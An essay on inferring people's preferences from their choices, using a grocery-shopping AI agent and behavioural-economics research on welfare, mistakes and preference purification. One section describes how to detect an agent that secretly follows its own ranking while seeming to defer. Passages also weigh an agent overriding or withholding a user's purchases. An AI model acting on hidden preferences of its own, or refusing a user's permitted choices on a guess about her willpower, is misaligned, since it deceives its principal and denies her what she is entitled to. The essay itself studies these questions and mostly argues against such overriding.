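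It's also debatable whether the long-run ranking is the one that should count. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a value of −1, exercising at the next step has a value of −16, and the benefit one step later has a value of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, here by dividing each value by one plus the number of steps until it occurs. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home.

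Skalse and Abate note that there is no clear answer as to which of these policies is better. Only exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces the weight given to an effect by the same proportion, rules out such reversals. The evidence they cite suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic. They prove that for people who don't discount exponentially, even unlimited observation may not be enough to identify the right policy.

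### Simplicity does not identify the preference

Discounting is one of many ways people might fail to act on what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) account for all of them by dividing a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both parts from it.

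They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the person's wants and produces the observed behavior regardless. So Mara's log is consistent with her wanting crisps, hating crisps, or caring only about the frozen meal. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even for an agent that knows what she would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

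Preferring the simplest explanation may not lead the agent to a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and they find that some very odd explanations are short by this measure. For example, Mara might want nothing and follow a fixed routine, want exactly what she does at every moment and never make a mistake, or want the opposite of what she does and always get it wrong. Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behavior. A realistic account would also have to specify which biases she has, how strong they are and which foods they affect, so it would probably be longer.

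Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out the reverse of a sensible one. If a planner and a reward function fit the log, so does the same planner with its aim reversed, paired with the same rewards with their signs flipped. Making both changes adds only a few symbols to the program, so the explanation that Mara hates crisps and pursues what she hates is about as simple as the explanation that she loves crisps and pursues them.

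Parts of the argument are informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the true explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on "reasonable" languages, and they conjecture that the realistic account is complex. The reversed explanation is harder to rule out by changing the language, because nearly any ordinary language can flip two signs with little extra code.

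People do often work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. This seems right, and it makes the result less alarming than it sounds. Nobody who knows Mara would think she hates crisps and orders them by mistake every night. But the shared assumptions don't help much with models A and B, since sensible people disagree about whether a bag of crisps at eleven is a lapse or a treat.

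Asking Mara helps, although her answer is also behavior that the agent has to interpret. An agent that believes her assumes that she knows what she wants and says so honestly, which is a much safer assumption than most of the alternatives.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer could learn by intervening. It starts with people who misperceive outcomes in a fixed way. A diner who remembers a fifth of bad meals as good would treat a restaurant that is good half the time like one that is good 60% of the time. This diner's visits would follow the same pattern as those of an accurate diner whose restaurants really were as good as the first diner remembers. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the visits could tell the two diners apart better than guessing.

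Confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, is easier to detect by experiment. The observer makes the person's favorite option fail several times in a row. A strongly biased person keeps choosing it after an unbiased person would have given up. This test can fail when the misperception is constant. Nobody has yet shown whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias.

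An agent that sent Mara stale crisps to see whether she would keep ordering them would be going well beyond anything she is likely to have authorized. The question about Tuesday's delivery is also an intervention, because it gives her a choice she would not otherwise face, but it takes her only a moment and she knows the agent is asking.

### Putting mistakes into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman made an early attempt to supply the missing assumptions. The only shortcomings they allowed for were false beliefs, random error and hyperbolic discounting. Some of their simulated people were naive and did not foresee giving in to temptation, while others were sophisticated and planned around it. Their program used a person's movements around a small map of restaurants to calculate the probability of each of many combinations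 of wants, beliefs and biases.

In one example, a person visited a donut store twice and a vegetarian café once, but the program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. On the trip to the café, they took a longer route, which makes sense if they were avoiding a donut store on the shorter one.

Fifty human judges saw the same three trips, and 54% of them chose the café, with a margin of error of seven points. Evans and colleagues take this as support for their model. It suggests that the model's inferences are uncertain in the same cases as people's, but the judges were close to evenly split, and the person on the map had no real preferences to check either answer against.

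A designer who adds biases to a model may add the wrong ones. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares programs that know which bias a simulated person has with programs that assume Boltzmann noise whatever the bias. The wrong assumption harmed the programs' inferences far more than the bias itself did. In one case, a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to the nearer of two rewards. A program that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearer reward is at least almost as good as the farther one, but the person never saw the farther one. Mara's agent could make the same mistake about the frozen meal at the bottom of the page.

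When the program knew the bias, irrational behavior was sometimes more informative about a person's preferences than rational behavior. The detour around the donut store is also informative, since someone with no weakness for donuts would have had no reason to take it.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of how people choose can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. Under some further assumptions, though, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and in experiments with several biases, better models consistently gave better inferences. The proof of that limit does not cover cases where several reward functions fit equally well, so it gives little help in choosing between models A and B.

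*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most of this work also assumes people don't change how they choose. Someone who has just moved to a new country may spend months trying unfamiliar fruit. An agent that took each purchase as a settled preference would keep sending her fruit she had tried and disliked.

### Choices compared with written instructions

Since choices are so hard to interpret, people could instead write down what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to score the agents. Their bonuses could depend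 on an agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

Ellis and Huang compared two agents, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the person's first 13 choices, and the other saw only the instructions. The first agent correctly predicted 74% of the person's later choices, and the second predicted 71%.

The difference is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question per person. An agent with no information about the person matched 65%, so most of the accuracy came from people often choosing alike. A conventional economic model that estimated each person's attitude to risk and assumed Boltzmann noise matched 75%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the language model's result.

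Two choices worked as well as the written instructions when the questions were informative. Informative questions either had no obvious answer or were designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, raised the match rate only to 68%. This suggests that an agent could learn more from two well-chosen questions than from a long list of routine purchases.

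The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while those Claude wrote from the same 13 choices averaged 1,546. An agent using Claude's instructions matched 73%. Written instructions can therefore contain nearly all the useful information, but people leave much of it out.

People whose choices departed more from standard theory gained more from showing an agent their choices instead of telling it their preferences. One such departure is preferring a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but preferring a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should not change. Among people who showed no such reversals, the two agents did about equally well. Among those who showed the maximum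 of four, the agent that was shown their choices did better by about six or seven points.

Results also varied a lot between people. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before seeing any results, each person picked one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users choose how their agent learns about them may therefore be good for their autonomy without making the agent more accurate.

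Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and found much the same match rates. But when the models received both kinds of information and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. For a shopping agent, the choice of model would then partly determine whether "no more crisps" outweighs six months of buying them. A designer should decide this explicitly, and the instruction should take priority because it also changes what the agent has permission to do.

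Choices between lotteries are also unusually easy to learn from. In a log of food orders, by contrast, Mara's avoidance of peanuts would look much the same whether she was allergic to them or just didn't care for them. An agent would learn more about the reason from her saying "I'm allergic" than from years of her orders.

### Why a high match rate does not show endorsement

The match rate treats the person's later choice as the right answer. Suppose someone tells their agent to avoid long shots and then, faced with a big prize, takes one. An agent that followed the instruction loses a point, even if the person regrets the choice. Ellis and Huang suggest studying settings where stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of present bias, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

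Models A and B make the same predictions about Mara's usual orders, so her agent would get the same match rate with either. If A is true, each weeknight order the agent correctly predicts goes against her long-run ranking. Testing the agent on next month's orders would not reveal this, because she would place those late at night too, under the same influences as the orders it learned from.

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could predict every cigarette the person smokes and still fail to identify what they value. Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences should have any authority over what an agent does, and thinks satisfying them may be only a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy.

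A high match rate is still useful, because an agent that can't predict Mara's choices probably doesn't understand her wants either. For goods like milk or paper towels, what she buys may differ little from what she would endorse buying. But to find out whether she endorses buying the crisps, the agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as her later judgment of the order or experiments on choices that people regret.

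### Inferring what an agent prefers

The same methods can also be applied to the agent. In Suleymanov's *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (2026), an agent sometimes follows the person's ranking and sometimes a ranking of its own:

agent's choice probability = α × person's choice probability + (1 − α) × the probability under the agent's own ranking

The number α is the agent's compliance, the share of the time it defers to the person. Alignment is how similar the agent's ranking is to the person's. An agent whose choices always match the person's might share their ranking, or it might have a very different one and always defer. An observer couldn't distinguish these cases from the choices alone, but a small drop in compliance would be a serious concern only in the second case.

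Suleymanov shows how to detect a mixture of two rankings. Under the Boltzmann formula, removing one option from a menu doesn't change the odds between the others. Suppose a shopper picks cereals X, Y and Z with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while an agent picks each a third of the time and so looks indifferent. When the shop runs out of Z, the agent's odds between X and Y move from even to 7 to 8, which cannot happen if it follows a single ranking. From this shift, we can calculate that the agent complies with the shopper's ranking half the time and otherwise follows its own, which is the reverse of the shopper's.

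That calculation requires data on both the shopper's choices and the agent's. With only the agent's choices, and at least four options, an analyst can nearly always recover the two rankings and see how far apart they are, but cannot tell which one belongs to the person. The method also takes the person's own choices as the standard, so an agent that copied Mara's late-night orders exactly would look perfectly aligned even if model A were true.

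Kops and Tsakas study agents that misunderstand which options they are choosing from. In their example, someone asks an agent for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization. The agent has a broader idea of economics than the person does, so it recommends a paper from a political science journal. Its ranking of papers might be fine, since the mistake was about which papers counted as economics.

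This makes an agent's ranking hard to verify. Kops and Tsakas show that an agent's recommendations can all agree with a person's preferences even when its ranking differs from theirs. If Mara's agent never suggests the frozen meal, it may rank the meal last, or it may wrongly think that the shop has sold out. A partial remedy is to offer the agent menus with only one item. If the way the agent interprets menus meets an extra condition, its responses to these one-item menus show exactly what it takes each item to be, and its other choices then show its full ranking. A tester could easily do this by asking for apples and checking that apples arrive.

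Purchase records also leave out the customer's reasons. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, imagines two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The bookings look identical, so they don't help the hotel decide whether to invest in soundproofing or transport. In simulations with invented customers, logs of the agents' choices settled none of nine such comparisons, while a simple program that read the customers' stated priorities settled seven.

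Mara's agent could lose track of her reasons in the same way. After it takes over her shopping, the new entries in her log are its own choices. If it learns from them as though they were hers, it will treat a wrong guess in March as evidence for the same guess in April. The log should therefore record whether Mara or the agent chose each item, and any reason she gave.

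## Handling choices that conflict

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value a coffee mug. Some students said, at each price on a list, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Others were first given a mug, then said at which of the same prices they would sell it. Students in both groups would go home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden recount in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016).

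The usual explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and selling a mug feels like losing it. That accounts for the gap but doesn't show which value is wrong. The sellers may have asked too much, the choosers may have settled for too little, or there may be no correct value. If an agent were selling a mug for one of these students and was offered $5, the sellers' valuations would be a reason to refuse and the choosers' valuations a reason to accept.

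The same thing happens with snacks. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Among workers whose snacks would arrive at the same hour, those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, like a Mars bar. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but that doesn't mean an apple is the right choice. If Mara's agent asks her on Sunday what she would like on Tuesday night, her answer may depend on how hungry she is when it asks.

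### Ranking only what never conflicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep the comparisons on which a person's choices agree and leave the others undecided. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, given the information available to the person. The second part, d, is the ancillary condition, which might be the time of the choice, the order of a list or a default. C(X, d) stands for whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation. The analyst then decides which situations should count as evidence of what is good for the person. Bernheim and Rangel call these the welfare-relevant domain, G. Their ranking, written P*, follows from one rule:

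x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) in G where both x and y are available, y is not in C(X, d).

Under the unambiguous choice relation, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) gives the example of someone who would accept anywhere from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. Bernheim concludes that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them, and doesn't try to narrow the range. If one student had given both of the median mug values, an agent using this rule could refuse $2 for the mug and accept $8, but it would have no guidance at $5.

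An agent couldn't use a ranking that ran in a circle, because it would always have a reason to replace whatever it had just bought. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no circles. Suppose crisps ranked above fruit, fruit above the frozen meal, and the frozen meal above crisps, and Mara had to choose from a menu of just those three. She couldn't choose fruit, because crisps are available. She couldn't choose the meal, because fruit is available, and she couldn't choose crisps, because the meal is. That would leave her nothing to choose, so the circle is impossible.

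The proof assumes that G includes every finite menu, but a purchase log doesn't include them all. Suppose Mara has never bought the frozen meal or the tinned sardines, and the shop always stocks both. She has then never chosen either one when the other was available, so an agent that applied the rule to her log alone would rank each above the other. To avoid this, it would need to know which she would pick if they were the only two items on the menu, and no shop will offer her that menu.

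Even with every menu included, P* can leave some pairs of options unranked. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. P* ranks a above b and b above c, but it doesn't rank a against c, because the person has chosen each of them with the other available. An agent therefore can't infer a missing comparison by chaining two others together.

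If the hour of the order counts as an ancillary condition, Mara's choices of crisps and fruit conflict. She has bought each when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other. Both rank above the frozen meal, but only if she has seen it, because Bernheim and Rangel would drop any situation in which she was wrong about her options. If she has seen it, an agent with her grocery mandate should leave the meal out. The agent could buy either crisps or fruit without going against anything her choices agree on, but P* gives it no reason to prefer one.

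P* is deliberately cautious about overruling people. Bernheim and Rangel show that if a person chooses something from a menu in a situation that counts, P* never ranks another item on that menu above it. They also show that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. A designer who wants the agent to choose between crisps and fruit for Mara therefore has to disregard some of her choices or use another kind of evidence.

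The length of a menu can create conflicts too. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps the shopper didn't really want jam, or perhaps thirty flavors were too many to think about. P* doesn't rank buying the jam against buying nothing. A shopping agent that cuts thirty jams down to two may therefore change whether its principal buys any, even if it picks the two jams well.

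### One accidental order

In the earlier example, Mara placed 126 orders, 90 for crisps and 36 for fruit. Suppose she then taps the wrong picture and buys the frozen meal. Crisps and fruit were both available, so neither ranks above the meal any longer, and the agent loses everything it had learned from the previous 126 orders.

Real logs contain mistakes, gifts and things bought for a neighbor, so a working agent needs to tolerate some conflicting choices. A designer might let x rank above y if the person has chosen y only rarely compared with x. Mara has bought the meal about 1.1% as often as crisps and 2.8% as often as fruit, and fruit 40% as often as crisps. Her rankings then depend on what percentage the designer counts as rare.

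| Choices of y, as a share of choices of x, that the agent ignores | Resulting rankings |
|---|---|
| None | None of the three foods ranks above another |
| Up to 2% | Crisps above the meal |
| Up to 3% | Crisps and fruit above the meal |
| Up to 40% | Crisps above fruit, and both above the meal |

The log doesn't show which row is right. At 3% the agent ignores what was probably a slip, while at 40% it ignores every piece of fruit she ever bought.

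Bernheim and Rangel discuss a rule of this kind, which they call a preponderance criterion, and see two problems with it. First, there are several ways to count. By number of orders, crisps beat fruit 90 to 36. By type of occasion, they tie, because Mara mostly orders crisps on weeknights and fruit on Sundays. Second, people may choose best in rare conditions. For example, someone may usually misunderstand a product's label and understand it only when a shop explains it in a particular way. If Mara thinks most clearly on Sunday mornings, counting orders gives the least weight to her best decisions.

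A low tolerance is therefore easier to defend, because it removes isolated purchases but not a regular pattern. Finding out why Mara made the odd purchase would be better still. If she asks for a refund and says that she tapped the wrong picture, the agent can drop that order as a misperception without using any tolerance. If she says that she was curious and rather liked the meal, the old ranking was out of date. Mara should be able to see whatever tolerance the designer chooses, because it determines which of her choices the agent will ignore.

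### When someone else makes the choice

To apply P*, an analyst has to decide which features of a situation belong to the options and which are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature belonged to the option, each option would appear in only one situation. For example, crisps ordered at 11:04 on a wet Tuesday would be an option that never came up again, so no past order could guide a new one. They suggest separating the two kinds of feature by asking what would change if somebody else made the choice.

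Some conditions of a choice concern only the experience of having the thing chosen. A planner who must give someone a red car or a green car can reasonably ask which one the person would choose, because the color is the same whoever chooses. Other conditions concern, at least in part, the act of choosing, and these change when the planner chooses instead of the person.

In one example, a person picks x over y at the last moment but y over x a day ahead. The conflict disappears if we describe the options more fully, as "x chosen by this person at the last moment" and so on. But if a planner chooses for the person, the options become "x chosen by the planner" and "y chosen by the planner". The person has never faced those options, so their earlier choices are no guide. To learn anything from those choices, the planner has to call the options simply x and y and treat the time of choosing as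 ancillary, meaning that it isn't part of the option. The two choices then conflict again, and the planner has evidence for both x and y.

Mara's agent is in the planner's position. If it orders her crisps, their flavor and the hour at which she eats them stay the same, but the agent isn't tired, as Mara is when she scrolls through the shop. So even if the agent knows exactly what Mara would have chosen for herself, that may be only an ambiguous guide to what it should choose for her.

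A designer might try to avoid the ambiguity by having the agent buy crisps late on weeknights and fruit on Sundays, just as Mara does. Bernheim and Rangel consider this approach in a footnote and say that no existing work on time consistency adopts it, because choosing at a given moment means something different for a planner than for the person. If Mara orders crisps only because she is worn out, an agent that copies her timing reproduces the effect of her tiredness for no good reason.

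But in model B the late hour changes what the crisps are worth to her. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the outcome, because food does more for a hungry person. Mara eats the crisps as soon as they arrive, so on Tuesday nights she chooses and eats them under the same conditions. If model B is right, her Tuesdays don't conflict with her Sundays, and crisps rank above fruit as a night-time snack. That ranking requires the agent to ignore her ten late orders for fruit, which would take a tolerance of about 11%. If model A is right, the hour is ancillary and the conflict remains. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will disagree about which conditions are ancillary, and their method works with any of these views, but the view an agent adopts can determine what it orders.

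Bernheim illustrates another difficulty with the example of Norman, a dieter who finds it irritating to turn down fattening dishes. His town has one restaurant, so he always orders from its full menu. If somebody else orders for him, he gets a salad or a plate of pasta without having to turn anything down. He has never chosen between those two outcomes, so his past choices can't guide the person who is ordering.

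Bernheim's "least problematic" solution is to assume that people don't care about the process of choosing, except as it affects what they get. An agent that learns from Mara's log has to assume something similar. But when Mara grants or refuses authority, she is deciding whether she minds having somebody else order her food, and the agent can't learn that from orders she placed herself.

### Reconstructing what a person would have chosen

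Many behavioral economists want a more complete ranking than P* provides, and try to get one by preference purification. They treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, then reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein do this in the book *Nudge*. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and consider a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

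An agent that purified Mara's preferences would try to work out what she would order on Tuesday night if she were alert, well informed and in full control of herself. If model A is true, the agent would probably buy fruit.

Purification is sometimes straightforward. Infante and colleagues accept it for energy bills, where suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. It's safe to assume that people would rather pay less for the same electricity, so a shopping agent could correct this mistake without knowing anything else about its principal. But there is no similar measure of whether crisps are better than fruit.

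One proposal concerns a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker suggested fitting the answers with a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor would then remove both effects and choose by the remaining preferences.

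Infante and colleagues question whether people whose choices violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, have made an error. Many people care more about the difference between a certain prize and a 99% chance of it than about the difference between an 11% chance and a 10% chance. The theory counts the two differences equally. But if you told these people that something had a 1% chance and then asked them what the chance was, they would say 1%. Their choices don't fit the theory, but they have no false belief to correct.

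Infante and colleagues' main objection is that purification assumes a single consistent ranking remains once the errors are removed. They call the assumed source of that ranking an inner rational agent, inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists don't believe that people literally contain one, but Infante and colleagues argue that purification makes sense only if people behave as though they did.

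To test the idea, they imagine a man called Joe, who picks cake when cake is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit is at the front. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but leave his feelings as they were. He now knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Those facts may not settle whether health or enjoyment matters more. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front.

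The same could be true of Mara. She might know exactly what crisps do to her sleep, have complete self-control, and still choose crisps on Tuesday and fruit on Sunday. In that case she has no hidden preference for the agent to discover, so it shouldn't tell her that she "really" wants fruit.

The doctor still has to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor adjusting the patient's answers to fit a workable model, as long as nobody claims to have found the patient's true preferences. They call this regularization and compare it to a study of unemployment that has to assign each job seeker one home address, even though some have two and some have none. Mara's agent could likewise follow her Sunday choices all week because it needs some rule. The designer should then describe this as a default that she can change.

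### Replies to the critique

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, divides the critique into three claims and questions all of them: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying preferences they never expressed. Hausman, the philosopher who named preference purification, treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person and doesn't think that satisfying them in itself makes a life go well.

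In Hausman's version of the cafeteria case, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that Joe would be better off with the fruit, without assuming an inner agent. If Mara says similar things about her crisps, her AI agent should lean towards fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Joe's regrets may depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he stands in front of the mirror and thinks about his waistline. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that just as much. He also values small pleasures and some spontaneity, and how he weighs them against his health depends on what he is thinking about at the time. Asking him which setting brings out his true self wouldn't help, because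 his answer could change with the setting too.

This is a good reply to any single expression of regret, but it is weaker when the regret recurs in every setting. If Mara regretted the crisps at midnight on Tuesday, at work on Wednesday and on Sunday morning, her judgment wouldn't be varying with the setting, and Hausman's conclusion would seem reasonable.

Another defense of purification does without the inner agent and defines rationality by how well a person's attitudes fit together, however the person arrived at them. Someone's purified preferences are then the ones they would have if their attitudes were made consistent but otherwise changed as little as possible. If Mara intends to look after her health and believes that this means choosing fruit over crisps, then intending to order crisps would be inconsistent, even if no part of her has worked this out.

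That avoids the psychological objection, but it may not produce a single answer. Mara could become consistent by giving up the crisps or by relaxing or dropping her resolution about health. After 90 orders of crisps, it isn't obvious which would be the smaller change. It also isn't obvious why the preferences of an imaginary, more consistent Mara should matter to the real one. Defenders can reply, as Hausman would, that such preferences are only evidence of what is good for her. An agent would then have a reason to suggest fruit, but only a weak reason to override her.

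Bernheim agrees with the critics that true preferences are probably a fiction. On Bernheim's account, people have many separate feelings and concerns and combine them into an overall judgment only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. How they weigh those concerns may depend on the setting. Bernheim would therefore respect people's judgments about what they ultimately care about, even when those judgments vary. He would correct only choices based on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences.

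A choice counts as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. In one example, Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and the red box contains apples, which she likes better than pears. Someone choosing for her should pick the red box. To show that she had made a mistake, she would have to say something like "I thought there were bananas in this one." If she only opened the yellow box and said that she wished she had taken the other, she might have known about the pears and changed her mind.

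By this standard, Mara's agent should look for factual errors. If she thinks a 150-gram bag of crisps weighs 30 grams, and would order fruit if she knew its real weight, her crisps orders shouldn't count. If she knows what she is buying, both her Tuesday and her Sunday choices count, and the agent still has no ranking. Bernheim makes an exception for addiction, where there is evidence that drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, but warns against extending it to every case in which people change their minds over time. Bernheim suggests that economists who always side with the long-term plan may be successful, very hard-working people who think others should be more like them.

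*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021) presents a dilemma for purification. If purified preferences are supposed to exist in people's heads already, it is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has them. If they are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may not reflect what those people care about now. For example, someone who knew every published fact might not want to read, but that is no evidence about whether a curious person today should have a book.

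Thoma's solution starts from people's desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. These desires may be too vague to settle every comparison, so when someone chooses differently in different settings, each choice may be an acceptable way of weighing them. Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives the critique on this reading, because it leaves such options unranked and doesn't assume that one of the choices was wrong. Dismissing a choice as a mistake requires strong evidence. Mara's agent could then treat both crisps and fruit as things she may reasonably want, and it should not withhold the crisps based on a guess about her willpower.

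Sugden replies in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that "context-dependence goes all the way down". Moving from preferences to underlying desires doesn't help if the desires also shift with whatever the person is attending to. On Tuesday night Mara may sincerely think that her health matters less, rather than just weigh it differently. This objection seems stronger against claiming to know Mara's fixed desires than against leaving crisps and fruit unranked. Sugden concedes that leaving options unranked, which is part of Bernheim and Rangel's method, needs no inner rational agent.

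Sugden still objects to the step that removes mistaken choices. He accepts the correction in Norma's case but not in a study of financial decisions by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi. Participants valued the same investment twice, once with its final payout stated and once with only its rate of return. When people who didn't understand compound interest gave different values, the researchers treated the value based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that payouts and rates of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. Bernheim seems right about this example, since people can spend a payout but not a rate of return. But Sugden is right that failing a test on compound interest doesn't show what someone was thinking when they valued an investment. An agent should be similarly careful about dismissing Mara's orders because she can't say how many calories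 are in a bag of crisps.

### Judging by opportunity

Sugden himself proposes to stop ranking outcomes by people's preferences and instead judge arrangements by how many options they give people. Under the Individual Opportunity Criterion, it is in a person's interest to gain options without losing any they already have, whether or not their choices are consistent.

Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You can't know whether at 75 you will want to spend the money on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. You can still see that a larger pension is better, and an adviser can recommend it without a view on what should matter to you.

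A second criterion, the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion, applies to markets, where one person's options depend on what others do. It considers every possible group of traders and every exchange the group could carry out with what its members own. Each of those exchanges must either be open to the group in the market or leave some member with less than that member could already get. Sugden shows that a competitive market in equilibrium meets this criterion, which is informative about markets but gives little help in deciding which snack to buy.

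*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that the opportunity approach has limits of its own. One limit, which Sugden accepts, is that the market criterion can only pass or fail a market, though he has since sketched a way to compare markets by degree. Thoma notes that the individual criterion is also incomplete, because it can't compare two sets of options unless one contains the other. Like Bernheim and Rangel's approach, Sugden's therefore leaves many questions open, though different ones.

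Under the individual criterion, Mara's agent should add options and avoid removing them. A button that reorders her usual fruit adds an option and takes nothing away. If the agent spends $15 of her $40 on fruit and she can't cancel, she loses every other use of that $15. If she can cancel for free until the shop packs the order, she keeps those uses until then. The agent should also leave the frozen meal on the list, even though she has never bought it, because hiding it would remove an option.

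The criterion gives the agent much less guidance once Mara has told it to choose, because a basket of crisps and a basket of fruit at the same price each give her something the other doesn't. The agent would have to follow her instructions. Infante and colleagues suggest that people who know their choices vary with the setting might still want their representatives to respect those choices. If Mara says "crisps on weeknights, fruit on Sundays," the agent can do that without deciding which choice reflects her real preference. It would be copying her pattern because she asked it to, which answers Bernheim and Rangel's worry about a planner who copies a person's pattern without being asked.

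Sugden would also let people authorize others to correct their mistakes, but only mistakes they admit. Most people will admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might welcome a regulator that makes the important clauses stand out. Sugden doubts that car buyers would admit to neglecting fuel costs, the mistake Sunstein uses to justify efficiency rules. Mara's agent could therefore refuse to buy crisps after ten if she has said that those orders are a lapse and asked for help, but not if it has only inferred the lapse from her log.

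Sugden concedes that his book says relatively little about people who want to limit their own future options, and that he was perhaps too casual in doubting how common they are. An agent will have some of these people as users. Mara may tell it on Sunday to block late crisps, and on Tuesday at eleven to lift the block. It would then have two conflicting instructions instead of two conflicting orders, and neither P* nor the opportunity criterion would determine which it should follow. When she sets the block, the agent should ask whether she wants to be able to lift it immediately or only the next morning.

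## Checking whether the person endorses the choice

The agent cannot tell from Mara's log whether she endorses the late crisps, so it needs evidence from Mara herself. It could show her a typical Tuesday order beside a typical Sunday one and ask whether she would change either. It could let her set a rule for her later self, such as a block on crisps after ten, and see whether she keeps it. Or it could ask her on Wednesday how she feels about last night's bag.

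The agent would probably learn more from her answers than from another fifty orders, but her answers would also depend on how it asked. Someone who is told that two of her choices are inconsistent may change one out of embarrassment.

### Showing people their conflicting choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, where their choices conflicted with rules they had said they wanted to follow. The rules were standard economic conditions for consistent choice, called axioms. One axiom, transitivity, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C.

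The subjects first saw eighteen rules, drawn with colored circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and their pay could depend on the answer. Six of the rules were standard axioms, six were their opposites, such as choosing C over A in the example above, and six were meaningless. Subjects picked the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

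Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. Wanting to follow an axiom didn't help people follow it. Those who had picked an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be chance.

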